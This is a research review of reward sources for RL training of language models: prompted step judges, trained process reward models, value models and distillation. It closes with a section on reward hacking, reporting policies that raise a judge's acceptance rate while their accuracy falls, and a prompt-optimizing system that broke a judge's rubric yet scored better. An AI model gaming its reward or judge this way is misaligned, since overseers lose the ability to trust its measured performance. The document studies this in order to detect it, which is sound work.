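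Step penalties beat the outcome reward in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the exception, Llama-3-3B with a single reply from the judge, they scored a point lower. With results this consistent, CAPO probably does help, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

In the CAPO experiments, reinforcement learning with the outcome reward did no better than the preceding supervised fine-tuning for either Qwen policy. CAPO's own best result for Qwen2.5-1.5B was only 0.6 points above supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues write that they trained every model to convergence, but their learning rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 2 × 10⁻⁸, one-fiftieth of the rate used for DM-PRM. If the outcome reward had too little effect at that rate, a better-tuned baseline might reduce CAPO's lead.

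Another is the size of the tests. Here is how Qwen2.5-7B did on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | Step penalties, at least two of four agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9 | 63.4 | +3.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.2 | 31.0 | +3.8 |
| AIME24 | 3.6 | 10.8 | +7.2 |
| AMC23 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 0.0 |

AIME24 accounts for half of the gain in the average, but it has only 30 problems, so its 7.2-point gain amounts to about two more correct answers. Without AIME24, the average rises by 2.4 points instead of 3.6. The result for Llama-3-3B depends even more on a single benchmark. Its accuracy on AMC23 rose by 9.9 points, but its average over the other three benchmarks fell slightly.

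Xie and colleagues also compared the voting rules on the same benchmarks they used for their final results. Picking the best rule this way makes the gain look larger than it would be on new problems. They report standard deviations over three runs, many below half a point, but these seem to come from testing the same trained model three times, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

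Outside mathematics, the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on three general reasoning tests with the outcome reward and 40.8 with majority-vote penalties. Llama-3-1B improved from 18.3 to 21.8 with the unanimous rule, entirely because its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 21.6% to 34.0%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 21.6% score is lower than that, possibly because the model often failed to state its answer in the required form, so some of the improvement may just be better formatting.

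### Household tasks and shopping

The gains from DM-PRM are much larger. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 iterations with GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, each with and without the judge's step credit. GiGPO and GraphGPO compare rollouts that share a state. The table shows the percentage of test episodes solved in each case.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop |
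|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gain for GRPO on ALFWorld is the most reliable. It appeared in each of three pairs of runs and on all six task types, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 30 points in familiar rooms and 23 to 35 in unfamiliar ones. The policy also learned faster, reaching 80% validation success after 70 iterations, while GiGPO took 120 and GRPO never reached it.

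The gains on WebShop are less certain. For GiGPO and GraphGPO, they are smaller than the variation between runs of the same method, which had standard deviations of 2 to 8 points. About nine in ten of the test goals had also appeared in training, so Fan and colleagues repeated the GRPO comparison with goals the agent had never seen. The credit raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points instead of 13.1, with only one run for each version.

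#### Learning from groups in which every rollout fails

In the first iteration, every rollout failed in nine ALFWorld groups (72 rollouts in total), but the judge still tended to score sensible actions higher. Steps in which the agent went to a new place, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the top tenth by credit. In 70 of the 72 rollouts, the highest-scoring step was an action that had some effect.

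After 10 iterations, the agent with step credit solved 35.9% of validation episodes, while an agent trained with plain GRPO on the same games solved 32.0% after 60. This early lead would be expected if the failed groups had become useful, but better credit in the groups with some successes could also explain some of it. Fan and colleagues did not train an agent with step credit switched off in the failed groups, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

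The credit also changed how the agents searched. GRPO's final agents spent 43% of their steps returning to places they had already visited and 14% going to new ones. With the credit, these figures were 24% and 38%. Searching more thoroughly made some episodes longer. In familiar rooms, GiGPO solved 63% of the episodes within ten steps, while GRPO with the credit solved 53%. But by the limit of 50 steps, GRPO with the credit had solved 90% and GiGPO 86%. In the shop, the share of episodes that ended with the wrong product fell from 26% to 13% with the credit.

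In familiar rooms, adding the credit lowered success on one type of household task, which involves two objects, from 81% to 68% with GiGPO and from 87% to 83% with GraphGPO. The judge's question discourages unnecessary returns to searched places, which might make an agent less likely to go back for the second object. But results for this task varied widely between runs, and the credit raised GRPO's success on it from 49% to 67%.

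#### A rule instead of the judge

Fan and colleagues also replaced the judge with a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The software turned these scores into credits as it did the judge's. The table gives success on the test episodes after 60 iterations, with one run per row.

| Source of step-level credit | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
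|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Outcomes of rollouts that share a state (GiGPO) | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Judge | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| Judge and GiGPO | 80.7% | 87.1% |

The agent trained with the rule ended up performing about as well as the untrained model, which solved 7.6% and 4.8%. Looking around or examining an object has an effect, so these actions satisfied the rule without helping to complete the task. The agent took them more and more often, and its success rate rose briefly before collapsing. With the judge, such idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

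This shows that a bad dense reward can be much worse than none, but the rule was too crude to show that the task needed a language model as the judge. The judge's prompt contains useful knowledge about household tasks, and a programmer could put some of it into a better rule, for example by rewarding first visits and picking up objects named in the task. Fan and colleagues did not test such a rule, so part of DM-PRM's advantage may come from the prompt rather than the model's own ability to judge steps.

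These results also all come from one small policy and one commercial judge. Larger policies fail less often at the start, so there would be fewer failed groups for which the credit could provide a useful signal.

### Factual claims

Fine-grained rewards seem well suited to answers that are accurate except for a few false statements. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer questions from supplied documents. Before this training, unsupported words made up only 2.8% of the text, on average, in the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to financial questions. But 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one with such an error, so a whole-answer reward would often penalize mostly correct text.

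Their judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the factual claims from an answer, checks each against the documents, and marks the words that make a claim wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it might mark only the percentage. Tokens in the marked words get an advantage of −1. Tokens in supported claims all get the same positive advantage, set so that the advantages in the answer add up to zero, and all other tokens get 0. If an answer has 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1. If an answer has no errors, every token gets 0, which removes any incentive to pad it with safe facts.

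Li and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same judge's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers that contained no unsupported claims. ConFiQA contains questions with conflicting evidence, RAGTruth covers several kinds of task, and FinLLM-Eval covers finance.

| Reward | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 |
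| Whole answer: any unsupported claim or none | 92.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Whole answer: share of supported claims | 94.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| Tokens: −1 if wrong, 0 if supported | 91.3 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| Tokens: −1 if wrong, +0.3 if supported | 84.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 |
| Tokens: −1 if wrong, +1 if supported | 76.3 | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| Tokens: −1 if wrong, balanced by supported tokens | 97.5 | 98.4 | 92.5 |

Only the balanced version beat the rewards for whole answers. The other three token-level versions did worse on every benchmark, although they used the same judge and were just as dense. A fixed bonus for supported tokens outweighs the penalties because supported text is so much more common than errors.

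The judge that supplied the rewards also measured these percentages, so they may be too high for all the trained policies. Two other measures did not use that judge. On ConFiQA, an automatic comparison with the reference answers gave the balanced version an accuracy of 80.2%, against 74.4% for the better of the two whole-answer rewards. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the accuracies were much closer, at 38.6% and 37.8%. A second language model also usually chose the balanced version's answers over the alternatives, but on the financial questions it chose those of the smaller policy trained on the share of supported claims in 58% of comparisons.

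Greater accuracy also made the answers less informative. After balanced training, only 58% of the larger policy's financial answers kept enough of the information in the untrained model's answers. The share was even lower with the whole-answer rewards, at 39% and 51%.

Li and colleagues also damaged the judge's labels on purpose. When they hid 20% of the wrong tokens from training, the share of financial answers without errors fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, it fell to 76.5%. This fits the earlier calculation that false alarms do a lot of harm when errors are rare. Supported tokens far outnumber wrong ones, so the second test also added far more labeling mistakes.

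*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives each whole answer a single yes/no reward. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with eight retrieved passages. The researchers argue that a simple verdict avoids partial credit and reduces noise from the judge's biases. Training with this reward typically ran for 2,000 steps. With VeriScore, a finer factuality score based on individual claims, they stopped after 1,000 steps to keep the model's general usefulness from declining. More detailed feedback therefore isn't necessarily better, even for factual errors. The deductive reasoning experiments described earlier also support this, since no kind of step reward gave a useful signal in them.

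### Search and other tools

*CriticSearch* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions that require several searches. The instruction-tuned version of the same model judged each turn. Average exact-match accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 31.0% to 34.3% for the smaller model and from 35.3% to 38.4% for the larger one.

The judge also seems to have made training more stable. In the plotted comparison, training with only the outcome reward collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, while training with turn-level rewards kept improving. Reported scores for collapsed runs come from the last checkpoint before the collapse, so part of the gain may come from training for longer. A baseline with better settings might also have lasted longer.

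Research on other tools has used judges similarly. *AWPO* (2025) has a judge rate whether an agent's reasoning is coherent and correct and whether its tool calls are appropriate, then combines this rating with the reward for the final answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that policies trained with a prompted judge's scores reached a given success rate in fewer training steps than policies trained with sparse rewards. In its experiments with GRPO, however, the judge scored the reasoning of each answer as a whole, so the policies received more informative rewards but no separate rewards for different steps.

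### What density adds and what a stronger judge adds

Most of the experiments above both make the reward denser and add knowledge from a second model. Separating the effects requires runs that make only one of these changes.

CAPO and BALTO kept the judge the same and varied how finely it scored. In CAPO, verdicts on whole answers changed the mathematics average by −0.4 to +0.3 points, while step penalties with the best voting rule added 1.7 to 3.6. But a program had already checked each final answer, so the judge's overall verdict gave the policy little new information. A list of wrong steps is denser and also contains more information.

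BALTO offers a cleaner comparison because its whole-answer rewards use verdicts on the same claims. Balanced token rewards raised the share of answers without errors by 0.8 to 6.4 points over the better whole-answer reward. Denser rewards therefore seem to add a few points here, but only when the verdicts are suitably converted into token rewards. Dense rewards without sound judgments did not help in RELC's random control and did serious harm in DM-PRM's rule control.

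*CriticSearch* is the most useful test of how the judge's strength affects results. It kept turn-level rewards but replaced the small judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger and newer model. The table gives average accuracy with and without Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions and on which scores fluctuated.

| Judge | 3B policy, all four sets | 7B policy, all four sets | 3B policy, without Bamboogle | 7B policy, without Bamboogle |
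|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 33.5 |
| Same size as the policy | 34.3 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 37.7 | 34.3 | 36.6 |

*CriticSearch* concludes that a larger judge gives better results, but the 7B policy's average fell with the larger judge. The whole decline comes from Bamboogle, where accuracy dropped from 47.2% to 40.8% (eight questions). On the other three sets, adding the small judge raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and switching to the larger one raised it by about one more. A stronger judge probably helps, but most of the improvement came from adding the small one.

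The small judge still had an advantage over the policy because it knew the correct answer. When the judge was not given the answer, the 7B policy averaged 36.6%, a gain of 1.3 points over the version with no judge, compared with 3.1 points when the judge had the answer. Bamboogle again inflates the difference. On the other three sets, the gain was about 1.4 points without the answer and 2.0 with it. The information given to the judge may therefore matter as much as its size.

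In RELC's Llama 2 experiment, the model reduced its own toxicity without seeing a reference answer, which supports the view that a judge need not be stronger than the policy. Cao and colleagues also compared RELC with the fine-grained method of Wu and colleagues, which gets dense rewards by sending unfinished sentences to Perspective. The most toxic continuation scored 0.050 on average with RELC and 0.081 with the fine-grained method. Both methods used dense rewards, so the difference probably comes from the source of the rewards, though other training settings may have differed.

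It is still unknown how much the judge's strength contributed to the results of CAPO and DM-PRM. CAPO always used a judge at least ten times larger than the policy, and DM-PRM used only one judge. Neither paper trained the same policy with both a weak and a strong judge, with each judge scoring steps in some runs and whole rollouts in others. That comparison would separate the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of step-level scoring.

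## Choosing between a prompted judge and a trained reward model

Step rewards can come from a prompted general-purpose model or from a smaller model trained to produce them. Published experiments give little direct help in choosing between the two, because hardly any train the same policy with both. Most compare a new method with outcome rewards alone or with an older dense reward. For instance, Xie and colleagues present CAPO as a replacement for trained step reward models, but none of the runs in their main results uses one.

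### Comparisons inside training

In an early comparison using rewards for whole answers, Lee and colleagues first trained a reward model on a language model's preferences, then later had the language model score each answer directly during training. Direct scoring produced a better policy. They noted that a trained reward model goes stale because it learns from an early policy's answers, and the policy then starts to write different ones. Both versions relied on a language model's feedback, so a trained copy apparently loses some of the judge's usefulness. The type of feedback may also partly explain the result, since the reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of answers while the direct version used scores.

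Cao and colleagues compared RELC with the fine-grained method of Wu and colleagues, which also rewards parts of an answer. They found RELC's text less toxic and slightly more fluent (a perplexity of 9.53 against 9.77). However, the fine-grained method's rewards came from the Perspective classifier, not from a model trained to score parts of a text, and a toxicity classifier may do badly on a sentence that breaks off before the insult. The result therefore favours a prompted judge over a classifier that may not suit the task. It doesn't show how RELC would compare with a reward model trained on marked passages.

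Fan and colleagues compare DM-PRM with PPO, which uses a learned value model. PPO solved 54.4% of household episodes in familiar rooms and 51.5% of shopping episodes, while GRPO with the judge's credit solved 90.0% and 72.2%. The PPO figures come from an earlier paper by Feng and colleagues, in which RLOO, a method without a value model, solved 69.7% and 52.1%. PPO therefore did 15 points worse than RLOO on household tasks and about the same on shopping. Most of DM-PRM's lead over PPO on shopping must then have a cause other than PPO's value model, such as the judge's outside knowledge or differences in the setup. Fan and colleagues mention two step reward models trained for agents, Web-Shepherd and AgentPRM, but do not train a policy with either.

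*ScalePRM* comes closest to a direct test. It checks each step repeatedly and can use the verdicts either as rewards during training or as labels for a trained step reward model. Using them directly as rewards made training unstable. With the trained model, the policy averaged 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Rewards based on the reference answers gave 38.0%, and random rewards left the policy at its starting level of 29.7%. This favors the trained model, but CAPO and DM-PRM trained stably with prompted judges, so the instability may come from the particular way *ScalePRM* used the verdicts.

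A proper comparison would also have to give both sources the same budget, because counting only updates can mislead. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They used the method that labels steps from finished answers to compute rewards during training. They cut each solution at five points, had the policy finish it four times from each cut, and rewarded each segment by the change in the success rate. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained this way was 1.5 points ahead of plain GRPO, but the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods could generate the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

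Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap at equal training time to 2.2 points. None of the four dense rewards that Singh and colleagues tested beat GRPO at equal training time. These were short runs with small models, and none of the rewards came from a prompted judge. Still, a judge that writes a long analysis of every rollout could also lose its advantage when training time is held equal.

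### What trained step reward models achieve

DeepSeek tried trained step reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that popularized reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, but gave them up. The paper reports that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labeling does not scale. DeepSeek also expected the policy to exploit any trained reward model, and retraining the reward model would take more resources and complicate the pipeline. The team still considered step reward models good at ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

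Only some of these objections favor a prompted judge. Prompting eliminates most of the labeling and retraining, but developers still have to decide where a step ends, and a policy can exploit a prompted judge too. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) names unclear step boundaries and heavy dependence on the judge's reasoning ability as the main open problems of judges that give verdicts in text.

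More recent work has achieved gains with trained reward models by using them for a narrower task. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B only to locate the first wrong step. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks for their method (last column) and the three methods they compare it with.

| Policy | GRPO | Average step score mixed into the outcome | Partial credit for a late first error | Credit only for steps before the first error |
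|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Mixing in the average step score left every policy worse than GRPO did. Crediting the steps before the first error improved all three policies, though by less than two points. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, HMMT February 2025 accounts for more than two thirds of the gain, and the average over the other seven benchmarks rose by only half a point. The share of AIME problems that the policies solved at least once in 128 attempts also rose, by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so the method did more than make them more likely to produce answers they could already find.

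Value models have improved as well. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that an ordinary value model does badly because it has to produce its number in a single pass, without working anything out. They trained such models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate than the small ones. Their own value model first reasons in text, then gives the policy's chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. They train it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

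reward = 1 − (outcome − prediction)²

If the policy goes on to solve the problem (outcome 1), a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.99 and a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.36. The value model keeps learning while the policy trains, so its predictions can adjust as the policy improves.

With this value model, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary value model and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC23, and the policy scored a point lower on AIME 2025. Shan and colleagues report that the gap between their method and the others persisted across repeated runs. The method takes about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as ordinary PPO. But because a value model only provides a baseline, its mistakes make training noisier without changing the goal on average, whereas a biased step reward can change the goal.

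The trained sources in *ScalePRM* and these two papers added 1.4 to 3.1 points to average mathematics scores, and CAPO's best voting rules added 1.7 to 3.6. The policies, baselines and benchmarks differ, so these ranges do not show which kind of reward is better.

### Labels, new tasks and new criteria

A prompted judge's most obvious advantage is that it needs no labelled steps for training. It still needs some for testing, but far fewer than the thousands of labelled solutions used to train a reward model. However, developers working on mathematics can download a reward model that is already trained.

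A trained reward model may not work well outside its training data. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Format alone can have a large effect. *PRPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tried three ways of cutting solutions into segments. The policy reached 64.4% with cuts based on entropy (how uncertain the policy is about the next token), 29.8% with uniform cuts and 2.4% with random ones. Bad cuts also put rewards on the wrong tokens, so the reward model's errors on unfamiliar segments may explain only part of the drop.

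A prompted judge is easier to move to a new task than a trained reward model, though it still has to be adapted. DM-PRM used the same decision model for household tasks and shopping, but shopping needed its own question, log format, weight and baseline.

A prompted judge's criteria are also much easier to change. *ExpRL* (2026) uses one prompt to score a whole solution against a reference and another to score a single segment. Both include an instruction to verify the work without filling in missing reasoning or correcting mistakes. If that instruction proved too strict, the developers could soften it and test the new version the same day, whereas with a trained model they would have to label the steps again.

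Training a reward model offers more precise control over the balance between false alarms and misses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) optimizes this balance in a step reward model called PRISM. When PRISM supplied the rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose by 11.4 points over the baseline. Developers can shift a prompted judge's balance only indirectly, by changing the prompt's wording, a threshold or the voting rule.

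### Speed and calibration

A trained step reward model can read a finished solution once and output a score at the end of every step. This is fast because the model generates no text, and Liu, Yu and colleagues measured a runtime only about 1.1 times that of plain GRPO. Xie and colleagues, however, list the number of calls as a drawback of trained step reward models, saying that they need one call per step while CAPO's judge needs one per solution.

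Setup also affects how long training takes. *PRPO* ran the same 7-billion-parameter model as a separate service on eight H200 processors, and the time per training step rose from 46.8 to 80.8. When three training runs shared the service, the time was still only 84.0, so the service had capacity to spare. The time prompted judges take varies just as much. A judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate hundreds of tokens per solution, and Cao and colleagues warn that waiting for a commercial service can prolong training. DM-PRM's decision model returns only probabilities, and it scored the 128 rollouts of an iteration in about ten seconds, less than 2% of the training time.

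Choosing a faster reward model can mean giving up explanations. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models that output only a score as needing little compute and often performing well on familiar data, but unable to explain their preferences. When such a model penalizes a good step, developers have to guess why. A prompted judge's written analysis gives them a place to start, though it does not always reflect the true cause of the verdict.

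Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often steps are correct, so that 80% of the steps with a score of 0.8 are correct. Whether this matters depends on how training uses the scores. DM-PRM subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a judge whose scores are all 0.2 too high produces the same credits as an accurate one. Calibration matters more for a method that needs a yes/no decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared thresholds on *ProcessBench* and found that their trained model located first errors best when they counted every score below 0.8 as an error. The more obvious threshold of 0.5 would have missed more wrong steps.

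Calibration is hardest when the question is about the policy. Shan and colleagues asked several models how likely Qwen3-8B-Base was to solve a problem from a given point in its solution, then compared their answers with how often it succeeded from that point.

| Model that estimates the chance of success | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 55 |
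| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 37 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 23 |

The prompted Qwen model did worse than always answering 50%, which would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. GPT-5 was far better at mathematics than the policy, but it lacked information about which problems this policy tends to get wrong. Stating the policy's size and average success rate in the prompt helped a little; without these hints, GPT-5's error rose to 0.164. A prompted judge is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether a step is correct, but a poor one for predicting whether a particular policy will succeed from that step.

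### When the policy outgrows its judge

A frozen reward source becomes less reliable as the policy improves. A trained reward model learned from a weaker policy's solutions, and the improved policy's solutions look different. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it isn't trained on a policy's solutions, but the policy's remaining mistakes are subtler. Cao and colleagues kept their judge fixed and acknowledge that the policy's output gets harder to evaluate as the policy improves. They suggest fine-tuning the judge as well.

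Developers who use a prompted judge can also replace it with a newer model. This requires little new code but changes the reward substantially. The new judge may score more strictly or use the scale differently, so developers need to recheck the error rates and the mean score for each kind of action before they continue training.

For a policy with a few billion parameters, stronger judges will be available for a long time. A company training its best model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so the judge needs some other advantage, such as the results of running the code or the reference answer, which made the judge in *CriticSearch* more useful. Judging an output can also be easier than producing it, as in RELC's experiment with Llama 2.

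### Training a small model on the judge's verdicts

Developers can combine the two approaches by having a prompted judge label steps once and then training a small model on the labels, as *ScalePRM* does. The judge can use long reasoning and many votes per step without delaying a training run. DM-PRM's household runs each produced 19,200 rollouts. Scoring all of them with four text-judge replies per rollout would take 76,800 calls per run. Labelling 5,000 rollouts with eight replies each would take 40,000 calls, and the resulting model could then score any number of runs on the same task.

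The small model can become more accurate than the judge, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did with filtered labels, because the judge's mistakes tend to average out when they vary from reply to reply. But the small model also learns any mistakes the judge makes consistently. Like any trained model, it becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so a long project needs new labels for replies from later versions of the policy.

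*ScalePRM* trained three kinds of model. The one that wrote out a verification of the steps before its verdicts worked better for reinforcement learning than one that judged the steps directly or one that judged only the outcome, but writing the verification makes it slower. Where speed matters most, Liu and colleagues recommend lightweight or cascaded checks. In a cascade, a small model might score every step and pass only the doubtful ones, say those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, to the slower judge.

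### Training a judge to reason about steps

Small models are poor judges when they are only prompted. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters, none trained for the task, rate four whole answers to the same request. On average, the models gave the best answer the highest rating only 17% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B, did so 32% of the time.

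Reinforcement learning can teach a small model to judge. StepWiser (2025) does so in four stages:

1. The policy learns to divide its own reasoning into chunks that each serve one purpose.
2. The policy finishes the solution several times from before and after each chunk. The change in its success rate determines whether the chunk counts as good or bad.
3. The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, reasons about them in text and gives a verdict.
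4. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

The judge learns which kind of checking leads to correct verdicts, so nobody has to write example analyses for it to imitate. But its labels come from finished answers, so a false statement can still be labeled good if the policy usually recovers from it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to check steps without the extra continuations, using only one label per solution that records whether the outcome was right. According to the paper, earlier methods that derived step scores from such labels often missed the actual error because they used the language model only to produce a number, not to reason. The value model of Shan and colleagues is a method of this kind, and the table above shows how much reinforcement learning improved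 it.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

A stronger model can also provide a dense signal without judging anything. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy writes a rollout and the stronger model, called the *teacher*, computes the probability it would have given to each token. The signal for a token is:

log q(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far)

q is the teacher's probability and π the policy's. Suppose the policy completes "10% of 8 is" with "0.08", to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.01. The signal is log(0.01 / 0.5) = −3.9. If the policy instead writes "0.80", with probabilities of 0.4 from the policy and 0.9 from the teacher, the signal is +0.8. Training uses these numbers as advantages. Averaged over everything the policy might write at that point, the signal is zero if the two models agree completely and negative otherwise, so the best the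 policy can do is to match the teacher.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads each rollout once, and the method needs no step boundaries, labels or reference answers. It also works when every rollout fails. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 74.4% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 67.6% and used about ten times as many GPU hours.

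Developers need the teacher's probabilities for text that the policy wrote, but many commercial services provide probabilities only for their own output, if at all. The teacher is therefore usually a model with downloadable weights. The teacher and the policy should also divide text into tokens in the same way. If "0.08" is one token for the policy and four for the teacher, their probabilities can't be compared token by token without extra work.

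The teacher also has to be better at the task than the policy, while a judge does not. The teacher's probabilities have to remain useful after the policy makes a mistake, when they become harder to interpret. After "10% of 8 is 0.08", a teacher might well continue with "8 − 0.08 = 7.92", so the steps that build on the mistake may receive no penalty. A correct method gets a negative signal if the teacher rarely uses it. To surpass the teacher, the policy also needs an outcome reward or a judge.

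### Which source fits which situation

These recommendations rest partly on the indirect comparisons above, so it is worth running plain GRPO with the same budget alongside any of them.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software can check the outcome and the policy often succeeds | Outcome reward alone | Training reinforces wrong steps in answers that end correctly |
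| The policy almost always fails at an agent task | Prompted judge that scores progress | Necessary actions score below average, as buying did in the shop |
| No labelled steps exist, or the criterion is still changing | Prompted judge, tested on a small labelled sample | Every new wording needs a new test |
| Mathematics problems like those in public datasets | Existing trained step reward model that locates the first error | Solutions in an unfamiliar format |
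| Many runs on one task | Small model trained on a prompted judge's labels | The judge's repeated mistakes, and labels that go stale |
| Only a small judge is affordable | Judge trained by reinforcement learning, or one that sees the reference answer | The labels reward recovery from mistakes as well as correctness |
| Training needs the policy's chance of success at each point | Value model that learns alongside the policy | About twice the computation of PPO if the value model reasons in text |
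| A stronger open model divides text into the same tokens | On-policy distillation | The policy stops improving at the teacher's level |
| No stronger model exists | Judge with extra information, such as test results | The judge checks only whether the result matches |

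## How a policy learns to exploit the judge, and how to notice

A judge can do well on labelled steps and still give bad rewards later, because training changes the text it has to judge. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 wrong steps, and the judge catches the 950 obvious errors but misses the 50 plausible ones. Its recall is 95%. Penalties then make the obvious errors rarer, while the plausible ones go unpenalized and may become more common. If the obvious errors fall by 90% and the plausible ones double, the policy writes 95 obvious errors and 100 plausible ones, and the same judge's recall drops to 49%.

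A policy is *reward hacking* when it raises the measured reward without doing the task better. This can happen without an intention to deceive, because the policy produces varied attempts and training reinforces whichever ones score well, including those the judge scored too high by mistake.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model kept rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The software kept whichever version came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The software filled in a 3 for every rating, which happened to be close to the average. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software adopted the broken instructions.

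### Judges that see no reference answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The only reward came from a frozen judge, which was given the problem and the whole solution, but not the correct answer, and output yes or no on whether the final answer was right. The probabilities of yes and no determined the reward, which ranged from 0 to 1. Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), running each pairing two to four times for at least 150 training steps per run.

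Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Training never raised the average accuracy of any policy-judge pairing by more than 4 points. But the judge's acceptance rate on the same problems rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

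Wang repeated the training with true labels as the reward to check that the policies could learn from this recipe. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.6. After the same number of steps with a judge as the reward, its accuracy was unchanged at best and 18 points lower at worst. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from true labels, which could be chance, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve. But several judges made it much worse, as the table shows. For each judge, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

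| Judge of the 0.5B policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
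| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measures the depth of exploitation:

depth = (share of wrong answers accepted later − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

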